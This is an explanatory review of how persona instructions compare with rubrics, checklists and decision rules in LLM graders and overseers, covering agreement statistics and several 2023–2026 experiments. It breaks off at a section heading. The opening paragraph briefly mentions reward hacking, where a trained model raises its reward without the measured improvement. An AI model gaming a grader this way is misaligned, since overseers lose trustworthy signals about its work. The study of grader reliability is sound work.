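# Persona Instructions versus Rubrics, Checklists and Decision Rules for AI Graders and Overseers

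## Personas, rubrics, checklists and decision rules, and how a grader's reliability is measured

Much of the text that language models produce, such as essays, chat replies and summaries, can't be checked against an answer key. Developers now routinely have a second language model, called a grader or judge, assess it, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Some graders are used only to rank models. Others are overseers, whose verdicts are used to block an output, raise an alarm or set the reward from which another model learns. A grader whose scores serve as that reward is called a reward model. Training against one risks reward hacking, in which the trained model's reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

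Designers steer a grader mostly through its prompt. They can tell it who to be, such as a strict expert reviewer, or what to check and how to turn the checks into a verdict. It is an empirical question which approach makes a grader more consistent, more accurate and harder to manipulate, and it is rather hard to answer because designers often use both in the same prompt.

### One answer, four prompts

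Suppose a pupil answers the question "Why does ice float on water?" like this: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice that takes up more room. Nearly all liquids behave this way." The explanation of ice is right, but the last sentence is wrong because most liquids shrink when they freeze. Here are four ways to ask a model to grade this answer.

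- A bare request: "Score this answer from 1 to 10."
- A persona instruction: "You are a strict physics examiner with thirty years of experience. Score this answer from 1 to 10."
- A rubric: "Score this answer from 1 to 10. 8–10: explains the lower density of ice and its cause, with no false statement. 4–7: gives the density but not the cause, or adds a false statement. 1–3: does not mention density."
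- A checklist with a fixed pass rule: "Answer yes or no. Does the answer state that ice is less dense than water? Does it give the arrangement of the molecules as the cause? Is every statement in it true?" A short program then passes the answer only if all the replies are yes.

The bare request specifies only the scale, so the model has to decide what a good answer contains, what a 7 means and how many points to deduct for the false remark. The persona instruction adds an attitude but doesn't mention density, lattices or false statements either, and a model might take "strict" as a reason to deduct two points or five. In the rubric, the designer has specified what counts and placed this answer in the 4–7 band, though the model still picks the number within it.

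Under the checklist, the model makes three small decisions and the program decides whether the answer passes. The reply about false statements should be no, so the answer fails. If the designer had required any two yeses instead, it would pass. The rule therefore sets the standard, and anyone can read and change it. The model still has to judge the physics correctly. If it accepts the remark about other liquids as true, it will wrongly reply yes, and the program can't detect the mistake.

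A persona instruction is prompt text that describes who the grader is or what attitude it should take, but not what it should check. A procedural scaffold is prompt text or code that fixes what the grader checks, in what order, and how the results become a verdict. A rubric is a written statement of the criteria, often with descriptions of score levels. A checklist is a rubric written as separate questions, usually with yes/no answers. A decision rule is the fixed formula or procedure that turns separate answers into a final score or verdict. A holistic judgement is one overall verdict with no record of separate verdicts on the parts. Using a rubric does not necessarily split the judgement into parts, since the rubric above still requires a holistic judgement.

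Decision rules can give partial credit. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that puts each criterion to the model in a separate call, to avoid what specialists in educational measurement call a halo effect, where an impression formed on one criterion affects the judgment of the next. For yes/no criteria, its rule adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, subtracts a penalty for each listed fault the answer contains, divides by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the density and cause criteria each have a weight of 2 and a false statement has a penalty of 1, the answer about ice scores (2 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

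In practice, persona prompts seldom contain only a persona, as the one above does. One prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) casts the model as an impartial judge and then asks it to compare two responses on "overall quality, helpfulness, correctness, and completeness", which adds a short rubric to the role. If such a prompt beats a bare request, the criteria may be the reason. An experiment can isolate the persona's effect only by holding the criteria fixed.

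Yagubyan's prompt is also pairwise, so the grader sees two answers and says which is better or calls a tie. The four prompts about ice are pointwise, so the grader sees one answer and scores or passes it by itself. Pairwise grading doesn't require agreement on what a score of 7 means, and a grader's harshness largely cancels because it applies to both answers. But it introduces a new source of error, since the grader may favour whichever answer comes first. The grader may also pick a winner on little evidence. Yagubyan's two graders regularly preferred one answer to the other, although their pointwise scores for the two differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten.

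### Reliability, validity and severity

Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same result when something irrelevant changes. That may be the run (the same prompt again), the prompt's wording (a paraphrase or a typo) or the judge (another model with the same instructions). Consistency across one of these does not guarantee consistency across another. Validity is how well the results match the quality the grader is meant to measure, and researchers usually test it against human labels. Judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing any more with people.

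Severity is how high or low a grader sets its standard overall, apart from how well it tells good work from bad. Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests, have long modelled it in human examiners. In the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to human and model ratings of summaries, the log-odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 and not c are

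quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold between c and c + 1.

The rater's severity is the same for every summary, so a harsh rater lowers all scores without changing their expected order. Anyone who checks only the order will therefore miss the severity.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much models can differ in severity. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores ranged only from .47 to .56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. On a set of English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages covered 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays,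 56% of all the essays were passed by the human reference but failed by one of the harsher models. Strict personas mostly affect the average score, and software updates seem to do the same. Moving from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points on unchanged essays. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats such a replacement as a threat to validity, because a reader may mistake the change in score for a change in the work.

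### Kappa, alpha, rank correlation and squared error

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose a human and a grader each pass or fail 100 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Human fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
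| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But two raters who passed 85% and 90% of answers at random would agree fairly often too: 0.85 × 0.90 for joint passes plus 0.15 × 0.10 for joint fails, or 0.78 in all. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32.

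A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A grader that passed everything would also agree with this human 85% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa with real graders too. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same yes/no criteria to AI-written research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

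Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction for any number of raters and works even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can count small differences between ratings as less disagreement than large ones. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the answers. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical distance between a grader's scores and the reference scores in scale points, giving large errors more weight.

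Squared error has a property that helps with diagnosis. Call each error e, the grader's score minus the true score, and call the average error b, the bias. Each error is then b plus a remainder, e − b. Squaring and averaging gives b², plus twice b times the average remainder, plus the average squared remainder. The remainders average zero, so the middle term vanishes:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

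Take three invented graders and four answers whose true scores are 4, 5, 7 and 8.

| Grader | Scores, run 1 | Scores, run 2 | Bias | Variance of errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh but consistent | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unbiased but noisy | 6, 3, 5, 10 | 2, 7, 9, 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Consistent and wrong | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All three graders have the same typical error, an RMSE of 2, but each needs a different fix. Adding two points to every score corrects the harsh grader. Averaging several runs helps the noisy one. In this contrived case two runs recover the true scores exactly, while with independent noise, averaging divides the variance by the number of runs. Neither step helps the consistently wrong grader, which overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones in the same way every time, perhaps because it rewards length.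 Someone has to change what it looks at. On a single run it has the same bias and variance as the noisy grader, so distinguishing the two requires a repeat run.

The same arithmetic applies to Sunkavalli's essay graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the twelve, with an RMSE of 243 points and a bias of −189. Removing the bias leaves a spread of about 153 points. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had an RMSE of 183 but a bias of only +30, so its spread is about 181 points. Once each grader's average offset is removed, Claude, the harshest, tracks the human scores most closely, while the more lenient Llama tracks them least closely. The human scores came from practice-essay websites and are a rough reference, so the ordering matters more than the exact figures.

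### How steady graders are from run to run

Yagubyan's experiment is the most intensive test of plain repetition. It used 29 tasks in ten categories, from coding to ethics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer on its own 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of a task's trials that differ from its most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each grader, and one reached 56%.

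Some features of the design push these numbers up. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so many comparisons were close calls. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so the flip rate mixes noise with any preference for a position. The graders also ran at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. At 0 the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

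Yagubyan also reports that a majority vote needs 11 trials, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. The 50-trial verdict comes from the same grader, so voting removes noise but not any error shared across trials.

Newer models are generally more consistent, but not uniformly so. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) re-ran four graders ten times at temperature 0 with the model version held constant. Verdict flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least consistent grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main grader, flipped about 5% of its pairwise verdicts overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, but its list of top models was the same in all ten runs. *ListQA* (2026) found a similar pattern in pointwise scoring of factual lists. When GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 samples five times, 86–90% of them received the same score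 every time, and the overall averages moved by less than 0.002. Noise on single items mostly averages out across a benchmark, but it can change an overseer's decision to block or release a particular output.

Removing randomness from a grader's sampling does not by itself make the grader more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models label summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their source. With random sampling switched off, each model was slightly less accurate than in its average single run, while a majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points.

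### Changing the wording

In Yagubyan's test of prompt wording, switching to a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan calls the two prompts equivalent, but one lists four criteria and the other omits them and asks for step-by-step thinking, so the prompts differ in how they tell the grader to judge as well as in wording.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes: a few typos, some extra line breaks, or synonyms for five words. They borrowed a model from exam design, where it separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. Here the answers take the place of the pupils and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that a wording p yields a score of at least k for an answer of quality θ is

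P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where β is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes an even bet, and α is how sharply the score responds to quality. Each wording gets its own α and its own set of βs, while the quality of an answer stays the same across wordings.

The fitted model gives two figures. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of estimated quality within each score level varies between prompt wordings, and the acceptable limit is 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimate, and the minimum is 0.7. None of the seven grader models met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries but failed on their coherence, where the variation was 29%. More detailed instructions usually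 made the graders less sensitive to wording, but they made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive when it rated how natural a dialogue sounded.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to the 0.7 bar because a ratio of this kind rises when the answers differ widely in quality and falls when they are alike, whoever grades them. Zhu shows this with a related statistic, the internal consistency of ten-item checklists. It was 0.522 when computed from the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 when computed from the correct verdicts, so a flawless grader would have scored about the same. The grader's errors showed up only when its verdicts were compared with the correct ones. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. The objection seems right, and it counts against using marginal reliability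 to grade the model. It does not affect the comparison between wordings, where the answers are the same throughout.

### Reliability without validity

Choi and colleagues also found that models rating generated images had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. Small text graders can fail in the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama 3 8B scored 300 responses three times with a rubric. It repeated its exact score on 97.3% of them, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high out of 100.

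*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. The models compared pairs of answers from three datasets: MT-Bench, which has human preferences between chat replies; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs chosen and rejected replies. All graders ran at temperature 0 with their built-in reasoning switched off or minimised. Most models judged each pair three to five times, with the answers shown in both orders.

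The graders were highly consistent with themselves, with an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most consistent, at 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, with the share of its verdicts that went to the first-placed answer 19 percentage points away from 50%. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts, and its kappa against the correct labels was 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as consistent, at 0.977, but its kappa was 0.84, so a buyer could not have used self-agreement to choose between the two.

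The study is less conclusive on another headline finding, that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues exclude items that humans called a tie from raw agreement but include them in kappa, so chance correction explains only part of the gap. Results also transferred badly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

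Much of the difference comes from what the grader is asked. On MT-Bench, where people choose the reply they prefer, no model exceeded a kappa of 0.51. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted factual answers into three defined categories and matched human annotators on 90–93% of them, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88.

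## Experiments that vary persona and evaluation structure together

To separate the effect of a persona from the effect of a grading method, an experimenter can write a prompt for every combination of the two. This is called a factorial design. It gives the average effect of each factor, and it also shows whether the persona has a different effect under one method than under another. Few researchers have done this with graders. The most direct test is by Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*

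### Zhang's twelve prompts

Zhang used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful material in seven categories, and collected one reply to each request from each of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply as harmful or not harmful under 12 prompts, producing 28,812 judgements.

Six of the prompts give the judge an expert persona, such as "a senior AI safety evaluator with extensive experience". The other six are neutral and only state the task. Within each group, three prompts require the judge to split the reply into claims, assess each one and call the reply harmful if any claim provides actionable dangerous information. The judge applies this decision rule itself, and no program checks the result. The remaining three require one overall assessment against a rubric. This gives four cells with three wordings each. All 12 prompts define harm as specific, actionable information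 that enables the behaviour.

On average, the judge called 11.4% of replies harmful with a persona and 12.9% without one. The rate was 10.7% for claim-by-claim evaluation and 13.6% for holistic evaluation. Both results are slightly surprising, since one might expect a senior safety expert to be stricter and a rule that counts a reply as harmful for a single bad claim to catch more. Zhang doesn't explain the second result, but instructions that are dangerous as a whole may look harmless when the judge takes them one sentence at a time.

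### The persona's effect depends on the structure

The averages hide a difference between the two structures. These are the harmful rates in each cell, in per cent, averaged over the three wordings:

| Model that wrote the replies | Claim-by-claim, persona | Claim-by-claim, neutral | Holistic, persona | Holistic, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
| GLM-5 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
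| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 9.32 | 12.10 | 13.47 | 13.73 |

Under claim-by-claim evaluation, the persona lowers the average rate from 12.10 to 9.32, a drop of about 2.8 points, and the rate falls for all six models. Under holistic evaluation, the persona lowers the average by about 0.3 points, and the rate rises slightly for two of the models. The persona's effect therefore depends on the evaluation structure, which statisticians call an interaction. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two persona effects, about 2.5 points.

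In the same results, switching from claim-by-claim to holistic evaluation adds 4.2 points when the judge has a persona and 1.6 when it doesn't. The overall persona effect of 1.5 points is an average of a moderate effect under holistic evaluation and almost none under claim-by-claim evaluation, so a designer who relied on it would misjudge the effect in both cases.

Zhang reports the cell averages but doesn't test the interaction between persona and evaluation structure. Wordings with the same number resemble each other across cells, so it is reasonable to pair them. Under claim-by-claim evaluation, the persona version is more lenient in all three pairs, by 3.6, 3.3 and 1.4 points. Under holistic evaluation, it is more lenient by 1.6 points in the first pair, harsher by 0.9 in the second and nearly equal in the third. This suggests an interaction, but with only three wordings per cell, a fourth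 could easily change the pattern.

### Rewording moved the results more

Zhang's headline result is that rewording a prompt can change the harmful rate even when persona and structure stay the same. For DeepSeek V3, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, a difference of 24.2 points, and prompts with the same persona and structure differed by up to 20.1 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall difference was 13.4 points, and the largest difference between prompts with the same persona and structure was 10.8 points.

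Zhang compares that 10.8 with the differences of two to three points between personas and between structures, and concludes that phrasing matters more than either. The comparison isn't fair. A swing is the highest value minus the lowest, so it reflects extremes, and Zhang also uses the largest of four swings for each model. The persona effect is the difference between two averages of 36 rates each, and averaging evens out extremes.

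The published rates allow a fairer comparison, which divides the variance in average harmful rate across the 12 prompts by source. About 82% lies between different wordings of the same combination of persona and structure, 12% between the two structures, 3% between persona and neutral, and 2% in the interaction. With only 12 prompts, a factor that had no effect would still account for about 9% of the variance by chance. Zhang's conclusion still holds, although the gap is smaller than the swings suggest.

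Most of the wording effect comes from the third version, which was the harshest in every cell. Its average harmful rate was 17.0%, compared with 11.0% for the first version and 8.4% for the second. The third version was the harshest even among the neutral prompts, which have no persona. One of these reads, in full, "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." The cause must therefore be something other than the third version's "seasoned content safety specialist" persona, which Zhang suggests made the judge stricter. It may be in the user messages that accompany these system prompts.

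The sensitivity is also concentrated in copyright requests, which had a swing of 39.6 points. No other category exceeded 5.4, and harassment had no swing because the judge found no harmful replies there. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so its swing alone contributes about ten points to the overall rate. The mildest and harshest prompts differ by only about 12 points on average across the six models. The judge might have looked much steadier on a benchmark without copyright requests.

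Changing the prompt had less effect on the ranking of the models. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of prompts was 0.89, equivalent to fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changing places. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe. The ranking was unstable for models with similar harmful rates, above all GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, at least two prompts ordered these two models differently in 83.6% of the samples. GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate by two to seven points under all six claim-by-claim prompts, but the two models were within two points of each other under the holistic prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so it was grading its own replies in this comparison.

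### What the experiment can't settle

Zhang had no human labels, so it is unclear which of the four cells is the most accurate. The persona may have prevented false alarms, caused the judge to miss harmful replies, or changed only the judge's severity. Other design choices can change severity alone. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers as right or wrong. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but design choices rarely affected accuracy.

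The experiment also doesn't compare a persona with a rubric. Every prompt, including the holistic ones, contains the same written definition of harm, which acts as a rubric, so there is no condition without one. A designer therefore can't use the results to choose between "you are an expert" and a list of criteria. The replies were also ordinary, and Zhang didn't write any to fool the judge.

Missing data is a smaller problem. Zhang dropped the 4.6% of judgements that a program couldn't parse, which is three times the size of the persona effect. The failure rate was similar for all prompts, which is reassuring. But the paper's check on these failures starts from swings that don't match its main results. For GLM-5, the check uses a swing of 6.4 points, while the main analysis reports 18.6. The check's figures seem to come from a second experiment, in which Zhang divided the prompts among three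 judge models.

The second experiment confounds the judge model with the wording, because GLM-5 judged all the third wordings. GLM-5 gave the highest harmful rates, and Zhang attributes this to a difference between judge models. But the third wording also produced the harshest judgments when Claude judged everything, so the wording may be responsible.

Zhang ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so can't separate the effect of new wording from variation between repeated runs. Yorke (2026) gives a rough idea of that variation in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, and repeating the same instructions at temperature 0 changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of them. The overall score moved by only about one point, because changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out. The 21.2% rate is probably higher than usual because Yorke chose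 two closely matched models. Noise of this kind could explain part of the disagreement between Zhang's prompts on individual replies, where kappa averaged 0.62, but it is unlikely to explain swings of 20 points in an overall rate.

Yorke's own factorial experiment varies the criteria, the output format and a short description of the task, but uses no persona. Adding the description, the closest of these to a change of framing, altered the outcome for a share of prompts 3.8 percentage points higher than rerunning did. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed several other instructions, altered a share 28.2 points higher than rerunning did. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also uses a factorial design, varying the detail of the rubric, calibration, and whether scoring is holistic or decomposed, but it keeps the same task instruction in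 all 27 prompts.

### A role and separate scores, tested against human labels

An older experiment has the human labels that Zhang's lacks. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-4 to rate a document's relevance to a search query from 0 to 2. They tested it on 3,000 query-document pairs from a research collection, where the person who wrote each query had also labelled the documents.

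Thomas and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of five optional prompt parts. One part was a role, "You are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages". Another was an instruction to score topicality and trustworthiness separately before giving the overall score. The rest were a short description of the query, a longer account of what counted as relevant, and a request to simulate five independent raters.

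With none of the optional parts in the prompt, kappa between the model and the human labels was 0.38. Adding only the role reduced it to 0.32, adding only the separate scores raised it to 0.60, and adding both raised it to 0.56. In 15 of the 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in the role, the prompt with the role had the lower kappa. The average loss was 0.03 without the separate scores and 0.05 with them, so there is little sign of an interaction. Over all 32 prompts, the separate scores raised kappa by 0.21 on average, the role lowered it by 0.04, and simulating five raters lowered it by 0.13.

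This is better evidence on accuracy than Zhang's, but it has limits. The role is a job title and claims no special expertise. Thomas and colleagues included it partly as shorthand for published guidelines on search quality, and they expected it to help. All 32 prompts also define the three score levels, so this experiment has no condition without a rubric either. The prompts didn't define the separate scores, and trustworthiness isn't obviously part of relevance, so Thomas and colleagues suspected that working in steps helped more than the particular aspects scored.

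Wording mattered here too. Thomas and colleagues paraphrased the best prompt 42 times, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no visible reason why some versions did better than others. That range is far larger than the effect of the role, though it is again the gap between the highest and lowest values. But the choice of prompt parts was fairly stable. They repeatedly picked the best prompt on one random half of the data, and in 968 of 1,000 trials the winner was one of two prompts that had the separate scores and no role.

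### Essay scoring and a wider range of judges

*Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) combined each of four prompts, one neutral and three with personas, with several ways of organising the task, such as scoring first or explaining first. Mistral 7B, a small open model, graded school essays that human raters had already scored. The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Average kappa was 0.480 for the neutral prompt, 0.508 for a teacher's assistant, 0.509 for an educational researcher and 0.477 for a creative writing mentor. The first two personas improved agreement slightly, but the creative writing mentor, which suited the task least, did not.

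How the task was organised made a similarly small difference, with scores from 0.513 to 0.533. These scores are for the best prompt of each type, so they can't be compared directly with the persona averages. Stahl and colleagues also don't report the individual combinations that would show whether persona and task organisation interact. Unlike the other two experiments, theirs included a prompt with only the score range and no rubric. It reached 0.529, compared with 0.533 for a prompt that worked through the rubric step by step. A model this small may have been unable to make much use of a rubric.

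More recent evidence favours roles, although the study did not vary persona and structure independently. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting strategies with four open models in 27 languages. A role suited to the task and language had the highest average correlation with human scores, 0.483, ahead of a prompt that asked for an assessment of each criterion first. But under every strategy, the judges used the same rubric and scored each criterion. Because the role was added to a structured prompt, its success doesn't show that a role can replace structure.

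Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the best strategy depended on the judge. Strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the particular combination of judge and strategy explained another 5.6%. Most of the texts were human-written references that scored near the top of the scale, and some strategies changed the language of the prompt, so these percentages don't measure personas alone. They are still a reason for caution about the results of Zhang, Thomas and Stahl, who each tested the combination of persona and structure on a single judge model.

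## Experiments that give a grader a role or persona

The effect of a persona depends heavily on the model that receives it. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave the same six personas to five small open models and measured how often each model judged correctly. The effect on accuracy ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 12 percentage points.

### Six personas and five judges

The judges marked two models' answers to 32,412 questions in maths, science and general reasoning, giving 64,824 judgements per judge under each condition. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the student model's answer, and decided whether the student was right. It had ten tokens (words or parts of words) to give only a verdict in one setting, and up to 8,192 tokens to reason first in the other. A program that compared the final answers supplied the true verdicts.

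The personas were a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. The table shows each judge's accuracy (%) with no persona and with the personas that gave the lowest and highest accuracy.

| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Lowest with a persona | Highest with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | short | 86.79 | 76.59 (lenient) | 87.08 (logic) |
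| LLaMA-3.1-8B | reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 (strict) | 84.49 (industry) |
| Qwen3-4B | short | 87.56 | 88.35 (industry) | 89.74 (logic) |
| Qwen3-4B | reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 (strict) | 88.01 (industry) |
| Qwen3-14B | short | 89.51 | 89.32 (safety) | 89.40 (lenient) |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 (strict) | 88.24 (helpfulness) |
| Phi-4 | short | 89.55 | 89.33 (lenient) | 89.88 (logic) |
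| Phi-4 | reasoned | 87.17 | 85.90 (lenient) | 87.26 (strict) |
| Phi-4-mini | short | 88.22 | 86.69 (helpfulness) | 87.75 (safety) |
| Phi-4-mini | reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 (strict) | 87.44 (helpfulness) |

Qwen3-14B's short verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across the six personas, less than the sampling error of about 0.12. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points with the lenient teacher persona, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 with the strict reviewer persona when it reasoned first. Personas also produced some gains. For example, the logic persona raised Qwen3-4B's score on short verdicts from 87.56% to 89.74%.

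That gain doesn't show that a logical attitude helps. All six personas raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's short verdicts, even though the strict and lenient ones ask for opposite attitudes, and all six lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini's. The condition without a persona had no system message (the standing instructions that come before a request), so part of the change may come from having such a message at all. The experiment didn't include a neutral system message, which would have tested this.

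A more serious problem is that these personas contain criteria as well as roles. The strict reviewer has to "penalize vagueness, missing steps, and incorrect terminology", and the lenient teacher has to give partial credit for partly correct reasoning. But under the main prompt, the judge must consider only the final answer. A judge that gives credit for good reasoning behind a wrong answer follows the persona but violates the main prompt. LLaMA's fall may reflect this conflict more than the effect of a role.

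Laddha and colleagues suggest that the lenient persona led LLaMA to accept wrong answers and that the strict one led Phi-4-mini to reject right ones. This is plausible, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two kinds of error. They also suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to influence the verdict. The gap between the best and worst personas widened with reasoning for three of the judges, but it narrowed for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

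### Strict and lenient judges under one rubric

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed the grader's role. Six models scored 600 Korean essays on content, organisation and expression, and 700 English news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, all on a scale of 1 to 5. Human raters had already scored both sets. The table gives averages over the six models, with rank correlation measured against the human scores. The lenient means are calculated from the paper's reported differences from the human mean.

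| | Mean score | RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, human raters | 3.486 | | |
| Essays, ordinary judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 |
| Essays, strict judge | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 |
| Essays, lenient judge | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 |
| Summaries, human raters | 4.285 | | |
| Summaries, ordinary judge | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Summaries, strict judge | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Summaries, lenient judge | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

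The strict role made the grader more severe but barely changed the order of the essays. It lowered the average essay score by about 0.6 points and increased the error by half. The small drop in rank correlation was within the range of chance on both tasks.

Splitting squared error into bias and variance gives a rough check, since the calculation uses averages over six models. On the essays, subtracting each judge's average offset from the human scores leaves a typical error of about 0.62 for the strict judge and 0.63 for the ordinary one, so the offset accounts for essentially all of the strict judge's extra error. On the summaries, the remaining errors are about 0.64 and 0.59, so the strict role seems to have added a little error of another kind.

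Recalibrating the scores by adding a constant to each would therefore undo most of the damage on the essays. Estimating the constant requires some human-scored work of the same kind. Each model also needs its own constant, since the strict role raised GPT-4o-mini's error on the essays from 0.518 to 1.199 but Gemma3-4B's only from 0.599 to 0.622. If a judge gives a 1 to both a poor essay and a very poor one, no constant can separate them. A developer who only ranks models may not need to recalibrate, but an overseer that blocks everything below a fixed score needs recalibrated scores.

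The lenient role clearly affected scores in Song and colleagues' results. Compared with the ordinary judge, it raised essay scores by 0.23, while the strict role lowered them by 0.61. On summaries, the lenient role raised scores by 0.29 and the strict role lowered them by 0.26. The ordinary prompt for summaries described the judge as "strict and consistent", which probably makes the strict role look weaker and the lenient role stronger than they are. Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect because they measured both roles from the human mean, and the ordinary judge was already harsher than the humans.

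This supports the argument that personas are an easy way to adjust severity. The lenient role brought the scores closer to the human ones on both tasks. But it also lowered the rank correlation slightly, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller error is partly an artefact. The human scores were high, so a judge that gave nearly everything a 4 would make small errors without distinguishing between the summaries. Adding a constant to the scores corrects severity without lowering the rank correlation.

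As in *SLMJury*, the roles came with rules. The strict essay judge had to give 3 or below wherever it found no specific evidence of quality, and the lenient judge had to give 3 or above unless it found an obvious flaw. Later experiments on checklists show that criteria can set strictness without any role, so these rules may account for much of the effect.

### Roles in search evaluation

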